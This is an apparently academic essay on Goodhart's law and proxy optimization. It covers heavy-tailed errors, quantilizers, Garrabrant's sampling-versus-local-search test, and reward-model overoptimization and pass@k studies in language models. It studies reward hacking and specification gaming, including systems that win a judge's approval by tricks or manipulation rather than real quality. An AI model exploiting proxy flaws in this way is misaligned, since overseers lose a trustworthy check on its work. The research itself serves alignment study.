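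$$\mathbb{E}[V \mid U=u] = b\,u, \qquad b=\frac{\sigma_V^2}{\sigma_V^2+\sigma_X^2}.$$

If both standard deviations equal σ, then *b* is one half and the proxy has a standard deviation of √2σ. The highest proxy score among 1,024 draws averages 3.25 standard deviations above the mean, or about 4.6σ, and that candidate's true value averages about 2.3σ above the mean. Ranking the candidates by true value would give 3.25σ. Choosing the best of 57 candidates by true value would give the same 2.3σ as the proxy, so ten bits of search with this proxy are worth about 5.8 bits with a perfect score.

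*Embedded Agency* (2019) calls this kind of loss regressional Goodhart and gives the example of choosing basketball players by height alone. The top-scoring candidate is worse than its score suggests, but a higher score still means a better candidate on average. Thomas and Kwa (2023), in *When is Goodhart catastrophic?*, stress that average quality rises linearly with the score, so under these assumptions there is no point at which one should stop optimizing.

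Multiplying each proxy score by *b* corrects the overestimate. This can change which candidate ranks first only if some scores are more reliable than others. Suppose true values have a variance of 1, and one candidate scores 4 with an error variance of 1 while another scores 5 with an error variance of 4. Their expected true values are 2 and 1, so the candidate with the lower score is the better choice.

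### One curve for every sampling method

Best-of-*n*, threshold sampling and exponential tilting all reweight the baseline by a factor that depends only on the proxy score. Two candidates with the same score get the same factor, so their relative probabilities stay as they were. If *m*(*u*) is the average true value of baseline candidates with score *u*, then every one of these methods satisfies

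$$\mathbb{E}_Q[V] = \mathbb{E}_Q[m(U)].$$

Drawing more candidates moves the winner further along the curve *m* but cannot change the curve, so under the sampling model, overoptimization can happen only if the curve turns downward somewhere. The curve is a straight line with independent normal errors, but other errors can bend it.

### Heavy-tailed errors

A distribution is heavy-tailed if the chance of exceeding *s* eventually falls more slowly than any exponential in *s*. Such errors can make selection almost useless. To see why, keep the true value normal with mean zero and variance σ², but let the independent error have any distribution. Integrating by parts gives the average true value of candidates above a threshold *t*:

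$$\mathbb{E}[V \mid U\ge t] = -\sigma^2\,\frac{d}{dt}\ln P(U\ge t).$$

The right side is σ² times the number of nats needed to raise the threshold by one unit. Selected candidates are therefore good only while raising the threshold further takes many nats. Each unit takes more nats than the one before if errors are normal, but fewer if they follow a power law, because doubling the threshold then always takes about the same number of nats.

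The table compares normal errors with errors whose chance of exceeding *s* is 1/*s*² for *s* ≥ 1. The true values and the normal errors both have a standard deviation of 1.

| Bits of threshold sampling | Mean true value, normal errors | Mean true value, power-law errors |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5 | 1.04 | 0.84 |
| 5 | 1.59 | 0.37 |
| 10 | 2.39 | 0.06 |
| 20 | 3.51 | 0.002 |

A little selection helps in both columns. When the errors follow a power law, though, the sample selected with 20 bits of optimization has a proxy score above 1,000 but is no better than an unselected one.

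Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove that this happens for a wide class of distributions. They show that E[*V* | *U* ≥ *t*] returns to the baseline average E[*V*] as *t* grows if:

- *V* and *X* are independent, and *V* has a finite mean;
- *X* is subexponential, meaning that the sum of two independent errors is about twice as likely to exceed a very high level as one error is;
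- the tail of *V* is lighter than the tail of *X* by more than a linear factor, so that *t*^*p* P(*V* > *t*)/P(*X* > *t*) goes to zero for some *p* > 1.

The second condition is slightly stronger than being heavy-tailed. It implies that a very large sum almost always comes from one enormous term, not two fairly large ones. A very high proxy score then nearly always consists of a huge error and an ordinary true value.

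They also prove a result in the opposite direction. Suppose that *V* is independent of *X*, has a finite mean and has no upper bound, and that P(*X* > *t* + 1)/P(*X* > *t*) goes to zero as *t* grows, as it does for normal errors. Then the average true value above the threshold grows without limit.

Exponential errors fall between these two cases. If the error has mean 1 and the true value is standard normal, each one-unit increase in the threshold eventually takes one nat of optimization. The average true value levels off at 1, so further optimization neither helps nor hurts.

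Heavy tails can arise from ordinary-looking errors. Suppose each candidate's error is normal, but some candidates are harder to judge, so the standard deviation follows an exponential distribution across candidates. The chance of an error above *s* then falls roughly as exp(−*c* *s*^(2/3)) for some positive constant *c*, which is a heavy tail. If we knew which candidates were hard to judge, we could discount their scores and avoid much of the loss.

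The results hold without a hard threshold. Tilting multiplies the baseline by *e*^(*tU*), which equals *e*^(*tV*) *e*^(*tX*), so if *V* and *X* are independent, it tilts each of them separately. The true value then has the same distribution as if we had tilted on *V* alone. The error uses up part of the KL divergence (half of it when both are normal with equal variance) but does no other harm. If both tails fall faster than every exponential and *V* is unbounded, we can make the average true value as high as we like by increasing *t*.

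With heavy-tailed errors, a limit on KL divergence gives no such guarantee. An optimizer can raise the mean of a power-law score enormously while barely diverging from the baseline, and Kwa and colleagues extend this result to every heavy-tailed score with a finite mean. If the true value is light-tailed, an optimizer that stays this close to the baseline cannot improve it much, so the proxy score can be enormous with almost no real gain, even if *V* and *X* are dependent. The theorem does not imply that training will find such an optimizer. Kwa and colleagues think that reinforcement learning with a fixed penalty is more likely to push both the proxy and the divergence up without limit.

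A proxy with bounded scores avoids the problem, but only if large values really don't matter. If an automated stock trader's rewards were clipped, a large loss and a ruinous one could get the same score, and the trader would have no incentive to avoid the ruinous one. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) also finds that how badly optimization fails depends on the tail of the gap between goal and measure.

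### Errors that depend on the true value

When errors are light-tailed, selecting for a high score reliably selects for a high true value only if the errors are independent of the true value. Kwa and colleagues show this with a proxy that is right on average for every true value. True values follow a standard normal distribution. The error is zero except when the true value lies between −1 and 1, where it is normal with a standard deviation of 2. Very high scores then nearly always belong to mediocre candidates with large errors, because errors that large are much more common than true values that high.

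The paper gives 0 as the limit of the average true value, but the limit is 1. A candidate with *V* near 1 needs slightly less error to pass than one with *V* near 0, and at high thresholds this small advantage means that almost all the candidates that pass have *V* near 1. With either limit, the gain in true value stops growing as the threshold rises.

The outcome is worse if only candidates with true values between −2 and −1 have the large errors. The average true value is then about 1.6 after 5 bits of threshold sampling, 0.7 after 8 bits and −1.0 after 11 bits. So 11 bits of optimization gives a worse result than none, even though all the errors are light-tailed and average zero. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) describes the same pattern for trained agents, in which the true objective first rises with the proxy, then falls once the correlation between them breaks down.

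Thomas and Kwa list independence between goal and error among the assumptions that real problems violate. For example, more ambitious plans probably vary more in value and are judged with larger errors. A commenter on their post found the assumption implausible in most applications. Smiling faces usually indicate happy people, but not in a world full of artificial faces. Similarly, an expert can usually tell whether a research proposal is good, but not if the proposal is superhumanly clever manipulation. *Embedded Agency* calls such failures extremal Goodhart, meaning that optimization has left the range in which the proxy and the goal were correlated. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) drops the independence assumption and concludes that the dependence between goal and error can be of prime importance.

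### Quantilizers and rare costs

If we know little about the errors in the score, we can still limit the damage they do by staying close to the baseline. Jessica Taylor proposed the quantilizer, which ranks the baseline's actions by score and picks one at random from the top fraction *q*. For example, if the baseline is the distribution of actions a person would take, a 0.1-quantilizer picks from the highest-scoring tenth of that distribution.

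This is threshold sampling with an acceptance rate of *q*, apart from ties at the threshold. It makes accepted actions 1/*q* times as likely and rules out the rest, so *Q*(*x*) is never more than *P*(*x*)/*q*. Let *c*(*x*) be any cost that the score leaves out, and suppose that it is never negative. Then

$$\mathbb{E}_Q[c]=\sum_x Q(x)\,c(x)\;\le\;\frac{1}{q}\sum_x P(x)\,c(x)=\frac{\mathbb{E}_P[c]}{q}.$$

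A 0.1-quantilizer therefore has at most ten times the baseline's expected cost, and a 0.01-quantilizer has at most a hundred times. These bounds hold even if nobody knows the cost function.

Best-of-*n* obeys the same bound with *n* in place of 1/*q*. It can return *x* only if *x* is among the *n* draws, which has probability at most *nP*(*x*) by the union bound. If one baseline plan in a billion leads to a disaster, the best of 1,024 plans leads to one at most about one time in a million, however badly the score is designed. Doubling the number of draws adds about one bit of optimization and at most doubles the expected harm.

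Limiting how much more likely any single outcome becomes also limits how much the expected harm can grow. A limit on KL divergence is not enough, because raising the chance of a disaster from one in a billion to one in a hundred takes only about 0.22 bits of divergence but multiplies its expected harm by ten million.

MIRI's *New paper* (2015) reports that quantilization is optimal among strategies with this kind of limit on costs. If a strategy makes some action more than 1/*q* times as likely, all the cost might come from that action, and the bound would then fail. The quantilizer gets the highest average score among strategies that respect the limit because it gives the best actions as much probability as the limit allows.

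The guarantee is weak if the baseline itself is likely to cause harm, and it weakens further over repeated decisions. If an agent makes 20 choices, each with *q* = 0.1, a harmful sequence of choices could be up to 10^20 times as likely as under the baseline. MIRI mentions repeated games as a setting where ordinary quantilizers do badly.

The proof also fails if the proxy leaves out benefits as well as harms. Suppose half of the baseline's plans have a hidden benefit of 100 and half have a hidden harm of 100. The average harm is zero, so the proof's limit of ten times the average is also zero, but a 0.1-quantilizer might pick only harmful plans. Carey (2019), in *How useful is quantilization for mitigating specification-gaming?*, proves that if hidden rewards have no upper or lower limit, only copying the baseline exactly has any guarantee.

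Carey also tested quantilizers on three simple games with deliberately poor proxies, using recordings of human play as the baseline. In one, a simulated hopping robot had to move forward, but the proxy rewarded it for leaning forward. The reinforcement learning agent leaned forward and fell over. In all three games, reinforcement learning got high proxy scores but low true scores, and the quantilizers got higher true scores. Compared with plain imitation of the human players, the 0.01-quantilizer did clearly better at hopping, but quantilizers did somewhat worse in the other two games, including the only one where the guarantee applied. Carey notes that the trained networks only approximate an ideal quantilizer.

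Local search has no comparable guarantee. On the round bowl in 1,000 dimensions, ten steps of gradient descent concentrate the results in a region with a baseline probability of 2^−10,000, so some outcomes become at least 2^10,000 times as likely. A flaw too rare to contribute to the baseline's expected cost could then occur every time. In a continuous space, any method that always returns the same point makes that point infinitely more likely than the baseline does. Carey's analysis gives no limit on how badly such a method can do.

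Ten rounds of best-of-8 selection choose among 8^10 lines of descent, so no result is more than 2^30 (about a billion) times as likely as it would be after ten unselected steps. Expected harm can therefore grow by at most the same factor. This is a weak limit, and it depends on the unselected steps being safe.

### An agent that can reach almost any outcome

Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, study the opposite extreme, an agent that maximizes its proxy exactly. They ask how much information about the true reward the proxy must contain for the result to be acceptable.

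A designer has a true reward for every outcome, between −1 and 1, and gives the agent a proxy for it. The designer doesn't know what the agent will be able to achieve, but the agent does, and it chooses the policy with the highest expected proxy reward. The paper compares the result with two reference points. The first is the best that a policy can do if it contains no information about the environment or the true reward, such as a robot that falls over and lies still. The second, *V̄*, is the best that the agent can do by maximizing a reward function that contains no such information. The first is useless but harmless, while the second may be much worse, because a capable agent would rearrange the world to suit an arbitrary goal.

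Performance counts as catastrophic if it falls below a threshold *V*† between these two. Call *p* the highest expected attainability of any outcome, which is the chance that a capable agent trying to produce that outcome would succeed, averaged over environments. The main theorem makes two strong assumptions: the true rewards of different outcomes are independent draws from one distribution, and they are unrelated to which outcomes the agent can bring about. To avoid catastrophe, the mutual information between the true reward and the proxy must then be at least

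$$\frac{1}{p}\;D\bigl(\mathrm{Bern}(V^\dagger)\,\|\,\mathrm{Bern}(\bar V+\bar\sigma/2)\bigr).$$

Here Bern(*a*) is a coin that lands heads with probability *a*, and *σ̄* is the standard deviation of the true reward when the agent maximizes the uninformed reward function. (The paper also assumes that *V̄* is not negative.)

A simpler version in the paper shows where the two factors come from. Each outcome is either safe, with reward 1, or unsafe, with reward 0. The outcomes fall at random into 1/*p* groups, only one of which is attainable. The agent will take the outcome that the proxy ranks highest in that group. Because the designer doesn't know which group it will be, the proxy must rank a safe outcome highest in many groups, and specifying each one takes information.

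Suppose one outcome in a thousand is safe, we want the agent to reach a safe one half the time, and *p* is one in a million. Raising the chance from 1/1,000 to 1/2 takes about 4 bits per group, or 4 million bits (half a megabyte) in total. Many training sets are larger than that. The requirement is prohibitive only if safe outcomes are far rarer or *p* is far lower. Marklund and colleagues suggest that describing one outcome for a coding agent might take terabytes, but the bound depends only on the information needed to find some safe outcome. If one in a thousand is safe, that is about 10 bits, however long the outcome's full description is.

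Independent rewards are also a strong assumption. They make the true reward as irregular as the shuffled scores in the no-free-lunch argument, so knowing that one outcome is good gives no information about similar ones. A second theorem in the paper allows groups of similar outcomes to share the same reward, and replaces *p* with the highest attainability of any such group. Marklund and colleagues argue that this may not help, because similar outcomes may be all attainable or all unattainable. But if each outcome in a group of a million has an independent one-in-a-million chance of being attainable, the group has a 63% chance of containing at least one that is, and the 4 million bits fall to about 6.

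The paper also proves that limited optimization can be useful. The agent tilts a distribution over the best uninformed policies towards higher proxy rewards instead of maximizing the proxy. If some of these policies may be better than others in the true environment, then for any positive number of bits, some proxy with at most that much information, combined with some strength of tilting, beats every uninformed policy. The theorem doesn't provide a way to find either. The result fits the argument for quantilizers, since in both cases the baseline is a set of harmless policies and the optimizer can change their probabilities only by a limited amount.

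### Garrabrant's test

Local search comes with no guarantee, but it does not necessarily do worse than sampling. It might reach a high proxy score by finding good candidates or by finding errors in the proxy. In 2019, Garrabrant proposed testing this by comparing the true values of sampled and locally optimized points that have the same proxy score. Because the scores match, any difference in true value comes from how the search works rather than from how high a score it reached.

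Garrabrant was thinking of an AI system that designs rockets. People could approve or reject the finished designs, or the system could also optimize each design against an accurate model of human approval. He suspected that approval remains a good guide to value even when one samples many designs, but that local search would find ways to win approval without making a better rocket. People could then no longer use their approval as an independent check.

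Peter Schmidt-Nielsen and a collaborator ran the test on small neural networks. The "true" function was a network with three hidden layers of ten neurons. They first trained it on 1,023 random data points, because untrained networks were so smooth that the proxy learned them too easily. The proxy was a network of the same design, trained to match the true function at 50 random points. They drew a million random inputs and recorded both scores. They then took 50 gradient steps from each input to increase its proxy score, and compared true values within narrow bands of proxy score. They repeated the procedure ten times and averaged the results.

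At equal proxy scores, the gradient-optimized points had fairly consistently lower true values than the sampled ones. In a second version, the proxy was trained to match the true function's slopes at the 50 points rather than its values, and the gradient-optimized points instead had significantly higher true values than the sampled ones.

A check that replaced gradient steps with best-of-100 sampling gave the same true values as plain sampling, as the curve *m* predicts.

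A small extension of the normal model accounts for both of the other results. Start at a random point and climb until the proxy has risen by *g*. Let *s* be the share of that rise that comes from a genuine increase in the true value. A point that ends at proxy score *u* started at *u* − *g*, where its expected true value was *b*(*u* − *g*), and then gained *sg*. Its expected true value is therefore

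$$b\,u+(s-b)\,g,$$

while a sampled point with the same score averages *bu*. Local search does better than sampling at equal proxy scores if *s* is greater than *b*, and worse if it is smaller.

Sampling depends on the accuracy of the proxy's values, which determines *b*, while gradient steps depend on the accuracy of its slopes, which determines *s*, and *b* and *s* can differ widely. An error of 0.01 × sin(1,000*x*) never changes the score by more than 0.01, but it changes the slope by up to 10. If the slopes of the true function and the error are uncorrelated, *s* for a small step is on average about the true function's mean squared slope divided by the sum of the true function's and the error's mean squared slopes. For a true function with a slope of 1, this error reduces *s* to about 2%, even though *b* is almost 1.

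A proxy trained on 50 values can be fairly accurate at most points but have inaccurate slopes between them, which would make *s* smaller than *b*. A proxy trained on slopes has better directions, but small errors in slope can add up to large errors in value across the space, which would make *s* larger than *b*. This explanation fits both results, though the experiment measured neither quantity.

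The shape of the landscape matters too. The chance that sampling finds a peak is proportional to the amount of space near its top. For gradient ascent, the chance is proportional to the size of the peak's basin, which is the set of points from which climbing leads to that peak. Suppose a genuine hill and some false spikes reach the same proxy score. If points near the top of the hill fill 1% of the space and points near the tops of the spikes fill 0.1%, a sample that lands near a top is on the hill ten times in eleven. If the hill's basin covers 20% of the space and the spikes' basins cover 60%, a gradient ascent run that reaches one of these peaks ends on a spike three times in four.

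Local search would be the safer method if designs that exploit the score form narrow spikes and designs that work form a broad hill. One commenter expected this for rockets, because a working rocket probably has many almost-working neighbours that lead up to it, while a design that wins approval by a trick, such as spelling out a message to its judges, would stop working after small changes. Garrabrant's worry rested partly on adversarial examples, which are inputs altered very slightly to make a neural network misjudge them. Both the commenter's expectation and Garrabrant's worry are plausible, and which matters more probably depends on the problem.

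The number of dimensions affects how large a proxy's errors can get. Suppose the error is the sum of 10,000 independent terms, each either +0.01 or −0.01. Random inputs have errors with a standard deviation of 1, and the largest error in a million draws is only about 5. A local search that can adjust each term separately can raise the error to 100. No feasible random sample contains an error that large, so Garrabrant's test can't be run at that point. The test can compare the two methods only at proxy scores that sampling also reaches, up to about 20 bits for a million draws.

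Commenters also doubted that random functions resemble the proxies people use. In a familiar story, a Soviet factory judged by the number of nails it made produced huge numbers of tiny, useless ones. The count was accurate, but raising it used up steel that should have gone into larger nails. Randomly generated networks have no such built-in trade-off, so the experiment provides little evidence about how often local search would exploit one.

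Carey's games do not settle the question either, because the quantilizers and the reinforcement learning agents reached different proxy scores. The closest later evidence comes from language models, where researchers have optimized the same proxy with both best-of-*n* and reinforcement learning.

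## Reinforcement learning and best-of-n compared on language models

Garrabrant's test needs a proxy, two optimizers that work differently, and a true score to check them against. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) has all three, and compares best-of-*n* with reinforcement learning on language models of the GPT-3 generation. It measures both methods by their KL divergence from the starting model. Each method's results follow a simple curve on this scale, but the scale is a poor way to compare the two methods.

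### One proxy and two optimizers

A reward model is a network trained to score answers as people would. Gao and colleagues used one with 6 billion weights, the "gold" model, in place of people, and treated the answers it scored higher as truly better. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of answers, then trained smaller "proxy" reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion weights, to predict those labels.

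They optimized the answers of a language model with 1.2 billion weights against each proxy, either by best-of-*n* or by PPO, which adjusts the weights so that high-scoring answers become more likely. With both methods, the gold score rose, peaked and fell while the proxy score kept climbing. Writing *d* for the square root of the KL divergence, they fitted these curves to the gold score:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d).$$

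The coefficients α and β differ between the two methods. Roughly, α describes the early gain and β the later damage. Larger proxies had a smaller β, so their gold scores held up for longer. The team chose the best-of-*n* formula using runs of up to 1,000 draws (about 6 nats), and it then predicted the results for up to 60,000 draws (about 10 nats).

By these formulas, best-of-*n* peaks at *d* = α/2β and loses its whole gain at twice that distance, or four times the KL divergence. Reinforcement learning declines more gradually, losing its whole gain at *e* times its peak distance, or about 7.4 times the KL divergence.

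The fall in the gold score rules out the simplest noise model, in which independent normal errors make the proxy overestimate scores but optimizing against it never lowers the gold score. Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to answers unlike those in the proxy's training data. For example, if longer answers were always better in that data, the proxy may keep rewarding length after it stops helping.

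Retraining the proxy on fresh comparisons should reduce this damage. Suppose a team does so in *k* rounds, each covering 1/*k* of the distance. If α and β stay the same and the distances add up, the reinforcement learning formula predicts a final gold score higher by β*d* log *k*.

### Why the methods use KL divergence so differently

Reinforcement learning needed far more KL divergence than best-of-*n*, both to reach its peak and to go past it. One reason is that training changes things the reward model ignores. Suppose a model begins one answer in 1,000 with "Certainly", and training makes it begin every answer that way. This habit alone adds ln 1,000, or 6.9 nats, even if the opening has no effect on the proxy score. Picking the best of about 2,700 answers also takes 6.9 nats. Best-of-*n* makes such an opening more common only if it goes with a high proxy score, because it treats answers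 with the same score alike.

Small per-token changes also add up over a long answer. A divergence of 0.01 nats per token comes to 10 nats over 1,000 tokens. Best-of-*n* selects whole answers, so its divergence stays below ln *n* however long the answers are.

The two methods also move away from the starting model at different rates. Best-of-*n* always samples from that model, and its KL divergence grows with the logarithm of *n*. Each PPO update starts where the last one ended, so the distance *d* grows roughly in proportion to the number of steps, and the KL divergence grows roughly with the square of that number.

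Gao and colleagues concluded that KL divergence is a good measure of how far one method has gone but should not be used to compare different methods. The mismatch can also go the other way, since a tiny, well-aimed change to a model can greatly alter its behaviour. Hilton and Gao made the same point in OpenAI's article, writing that "not all nats are equal". Best-of-*n* achieves more per nat when there are few nats, but needs more computation than reinforcement learning when there are many.

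The two methods looked much more alike when the team plotted the gold score against the proxy score. This plot leaves out any change that affects neither score, and it is close to the comparison Garrabrant proposed. Methods that only reweight the baseline by proxy score must all follow the curve *m*, the average true value at each score. Reinforcement learning doesn't have to, because it could find answers that the proxy overrates by an unusual amount. In these experiments, reinforcement learning at first had a lower gold score than best-of-*n* at the same proxy score, but its gold score later reached a higher peak.

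So local search did not do consistently worse than sampling here. But the test may have been mild, because the gold model and the proxies were all reward models built on GPT-3 and may have shared some errors. Human judges could disagree with a proxy in other ways.

Gao and colleagues also tried adding a KL penalty to reinforcement learning. At a given divergence, the penalty raised the proxy score but not the gold score, so it worked much like stopping training early. They warn that this result may depend on the training settings.

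Training without a separate reward model has the same problem. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024), Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues studied methods such as direct preference optimization, which train a language model directly on pairs of better and worse answers. They trained models with 1 billion to 6.9 billion weights to summarize Reddit posts, and had GPT-4 judge the summaries. Quality again rose and then fell as KL divergence increased, and many runs with a loose KL limit peaked after a quarter of the training data. The reinforcement learning curve fitted these results well, but a quadratic in *d*, the shape that describes best-of-*n*, fitted about equally well, so the shape of the curve isn't enough to tell which kind of optimizer produced it.

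### How much optimization the preference data can support

A proxy trained on more comparisons should withstand more optimization. In Aouad and colleagues' derivation, the achievable gain grows as √min(log *M*, *K*), where *M* is the number of comparisons and *K* is the KL divergence in nats.

The *K* part is the limit σ√(2*K*) from earlier. For the *M* part, they imagine a large pool of possible answers whose true scores are independent normal draws. *M* comparisons involve at most 2*M* answers, and the data say nothing about the rest. If a share *p* of all answers suits a given prompt, the optimizer can at best pick the highest of about 2*pM* draws. The gain is then at most about

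$$\sigma\sqrt{2\ln(2pM)}.$$

A simple design comes close to this limit. Comparing every pair among √(2*M*) answers takes about *M* comparisons and ranks them all, so the optimizer can pick the best of the roughly *p*√(2*M*) answers that suit the prompt. The square root only halves the logarithm, so for large *M* the gain is smaller than the limit by a factor of about √2. The gain grows at the same rate with noisy comparisons, though more of them may be needed before this growth appears.

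On this account, optimizing a reward model resembles best-of-*n* with a limited number of useful candidates. It also implies that extra data helps slowly, since going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises √log *M* by only 40%.

To test the law, Aouad and colleagues used a gold reward model with 70 billion weights and proxies with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion. They used a 4-billion-weight Qwen3 model to generate 600 answers to each of 1,000 prompts, then paired the answers to get 300,000 comparisons. They trained proxies on different amounts of this data, ran best-of-*n* on 128 new prompts with *n* up to 8,192, and recorded the highest average gold score each proxy reached. In some runs they added noise that reversed about a third of the labels.

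The table shows *R*², the share of the variation in peak gold score that each formula explains.

| Proxy | Labels | Method | √log *M* | log *M* | √*M* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | exact | best-of-*n* | 0.992 | 0.990 | 0.803 |
| 0.6 billion | exact | tilting | 0.991 | 0.988 | 0.795 |
| 0.6 billion | noisy | best-of-*n* | 0.951 | 0.954 | 0.775 |
| 0.6 billion | noisy | tilting | 0.947 | 0.949 | 0.767 |
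| 1.7 billion | noisy | best-of-*n* | 0.963 | 0.957 | 0.743 |
| 4 billion | exact | tilting | 0.970 | 0.963 | 0.721 |

Logarithmic growth clearly fits the results better than growth with √*M*, but √log *M* and log *M* fit almost equally well. For the smallest proxy with noisy labels, log *M* fits slightly better. The two are hard to tell apart because the range of data is too narrow. Between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, √log *M* plotted against log *M* deviates from a straight line by at most about 4% of its total rise.

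The experiment also leaves half of the law untested, because the main fits use the peak over all *n* and so provide little evidence about *K*. The team varied *M* by adding prompts, with 300 comparisons for each, so the data always became more varied as it grew.

The rows for tilting come from reweighting the base model's answers, not from a trained model. For each prompt, Aouad and colleagues sampled 8,192 answers and gave more weight to those with high proxy scores. The divergence of the new weights from equal weights could not exceed ln 8,192, or about 9 nats. Aouad and colleagues leave the question of whether reinforcement learning follows the same law to future work.

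The theory does not explain why the gold score eventually falls, because the proxy in the proof equals the expected true score given the comparisons, so raising the proxy raises the true score by the same amount on average. The law therefore describes the height of the peak but not the decline after it.

### When more draws start to hurt

Two papers from 2025 examine where best-of-*n* passes its peak. Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, start from the proxy rank *u* of each answer. Best-of-*n* multiplies the density at rank *u* by *nu*^(*n*−1). Raising *n* slightly takes probability away from ranks below *e*^(−1/*n*) and adds it to ranks above. If *m*(*u*) is the average true score at rank *u*, the peak comes where the two effects balance:

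$$\int_0^1 m(u)\,(1+n\ln u)\,u^{n-1}\,du = 0.$$

Suppose *m*(*u*) = *u* − *u*^100. The true score then rises with the proxy over the bottom 95% of answers and drops to zero at the very top. Best-of-*n* has a mean true score of

$$\frac{n}{n+1}-\frac{n}{n+100},$$

which is 0.49 for a single draw, peaks at 0.82 for ten draws, and falls to 0.09 for 1,000.

Under best-of-*n*, the mean true score has at most one turning point as *n* grows if *m* itself has at most one. Khalaf and colleagues state this for any bounded true score that is never negative, which is too general. If we add *u*^10,000 to the example, so that the rarest top answers are excellent, the mean is 0.82 for ten draws, 0.18 for 1,000 and 0.51 for 10,000, and then approaches 1.

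They tested their method on 800 prompts, with 12,600 answers to each from a language model with 1.4 billion weights. The proxies had only 44 million weights, and the team trained some of them on data with a quarter of the labels wrong. When the true score peaked and then fell, the balance condition gave the best *n*. But using the condition requires a sample of true scores, which are scarce in practice. When the proxy disagreed with the true score throughout, the best choice was not to optimize.

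Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, study how much damage a proxy can do when its mean squared error on ordinary answers is ε². Best-of-*n* makes no answer more than *n* times as likely, so the mean squared error on the answers it selects is at most *n*ε². If scores run from 0 to 1 and ε is 0.01, the typical error could be as large as 0.1 for the best of 100. For the best of 10,000 it could be as large as 1, the full range of scores, so a proxy that is very accurate on average can be worthless on the answers it selects.

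Huang and colleagues prove that best-of-*n* can get worse once *n* passes a critical value, and they observed this on GSM8K. No other method can entirely avoid loss from proxy error if good answers are rare. If the best policy picks at random from a set of good answers that make up a share *p* of the base model's output, some proxy with error ε causes a loss of at least ε/(4√*p*). For *p* = 1/2,500 and ε = 0.01, this is 0.125. They also give a method that limits how much more likely any answer can become, and prove that its performance does not degrade as the number of draws grows.

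The quality of the proxy also matters in practice. In an experiment in *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens*, large numbers of draws made the selected answers worse when a weak reward model was used to select them. Soft best-of-*n* reduced the harm.

### Whether trained models solve anything new

Some tasks have a reliable checker, such as a known answer to a mathematics problem or tests for a program. Reinforcement learning can then reward success directly, so flaws in the proxy matter less. We can therefore ask whether training does more than select from outputs the base model already produces.

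The usual measure is pass@*k*, the share of problems for which at least one of *k* attempts succeeds. If a model solves a problem once in 2^*b* tries, solving it every time takes *b* bits of optimization. Since 256 is 2^8, pass@256 is roughly the share of problems within eight bits of the base model.

*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared models trained with reinforcement learning against their base models on mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. Most of the models had between 7 and 32 billion weights. The trained models solved more problems when given one attempt at each, but the base models solved more when given tens or hundreds. On Minerva, a set of science and mathematics problems, a 32-billion-weight base model solved about 9% more problems than its trained version when both had 128 attempts at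 each problem. In one training run, success on a single attempt rose from 26.1% to 42.5%, while the share of problems solved at least once in 256 attempts (pass@256) fell.

Lucky guesses do not explain this. The team read each model's solutions to the hardest GSM8K problems it had solved, and found at least one valid chain of reasoning for 24 of the base model's 25 problems and 23 of the trained model's 25.

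They also argued that the trained model's solutions already lie within the base model's distribution, because they were about as predictable to the base model, token by token, as its own more typical answers. This evidence is weaker because it comes from two problems and because an average over tokens can hide a few decisive ones. A single token with a probability of one in a million adds only 0.014 nats per token to the average for a 1,000-token solution, but the base model would need about a million tries to produce that token.

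Later work has found similar patterns. In *What Broke & Why* (2026), training a 14-billion-weight Qwen3 model raised its single-attempt success by 2.1 percentage points but lowered pass@64 from 66.7% to 63.3%. *Beyond Reasoning* (2026) reports that training also helps models recall facts, and that the advantage is large up to 64 attempts but narrows as the number of attempts approaches 256.

Other studies found that trained models kept their lead at large *k*, but such comparisons need equal conditions. In *Steepest Paths First* (2026), the starting model did much worse when its prompt discouraged long reasoning. When both models used the same reasoning format and a 16,000-token limit, it came close to the trained model at large *k*. Training still raised single-attempt success by 7.2 points and shortened answers by a quarter.

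Yang (2026), in *What Outcome RL Buys*, examined this effect in 20 published models, comparing each with the reasoning model it started from. He divided the change in single-attempt success into three parts:

- finishing, or answering before the token limit;
- reliability, or being right more often once finished;
- reach, or solving problems that the starting model got wrong in all eight attempts, minus the reverse.

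With limits of 4,000 and 8,000 tokens, finishing answers within the limit accounted for 82% of the change. The starting models could close much of this gap with more tokens. On the problems where training helped most at 4,000 tokens, the trained models solved 68% and the starting models solved 44%. With 64,000 tokens, the starting models solved 80% of the same problems. Where the starting model already finished nearly all its answers, the gain was mostly in reliability.

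Reach never added more than 2.1 points. Yang checked 144 physics problems that only a trained model had solved, and only 3.5% of these solutions held up when he resampled or read the answers. His main physics set left out problems that another base model never solved, which limits how much reach he could measure. A separate set without this filter supported the result.

### Problems that repeated sampling did not solve

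Training can go much further when it rewards partial progress. Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025) tested this in *RL Grokking Recipe* with puzzles based on Manufactoria, a game in which players build factories that sort robots by patterns of coloured tape. They invented new puzzles and a new programming language for the solutions, so no model could have seen either before. A 4-billion-weight Qwen3 model tried each of the 100 test puzzles 128 times and failed all 12,800 attempts, so its average success rate was probably below 1 in 4,000, a distance of at least 12 bits.

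Training with a pass-or-fail reward made no progress. The team then rewarded the share of tests that each program passed. Performance improved for about 100 steps and then levelled off, with almost no complete solutions. The team then switched back to the pass-or-fail reward. Fewer than 1% of attempts succeeded for about 450 more steps, and then the success rate rose abruptly to nearly 100%.

Hill climbing on the hundred-digit string likewise made no progress until close guesses earned partial credit. The trained model also solved new puzzles in a single attempt, whereas a sampler would have to search again for each one. The model did worse on problems that needed a different kind of solution from those in training. Sun and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning can either sharpen existing skills or find new ones, depending on the rewards, the problems and the training recipe.

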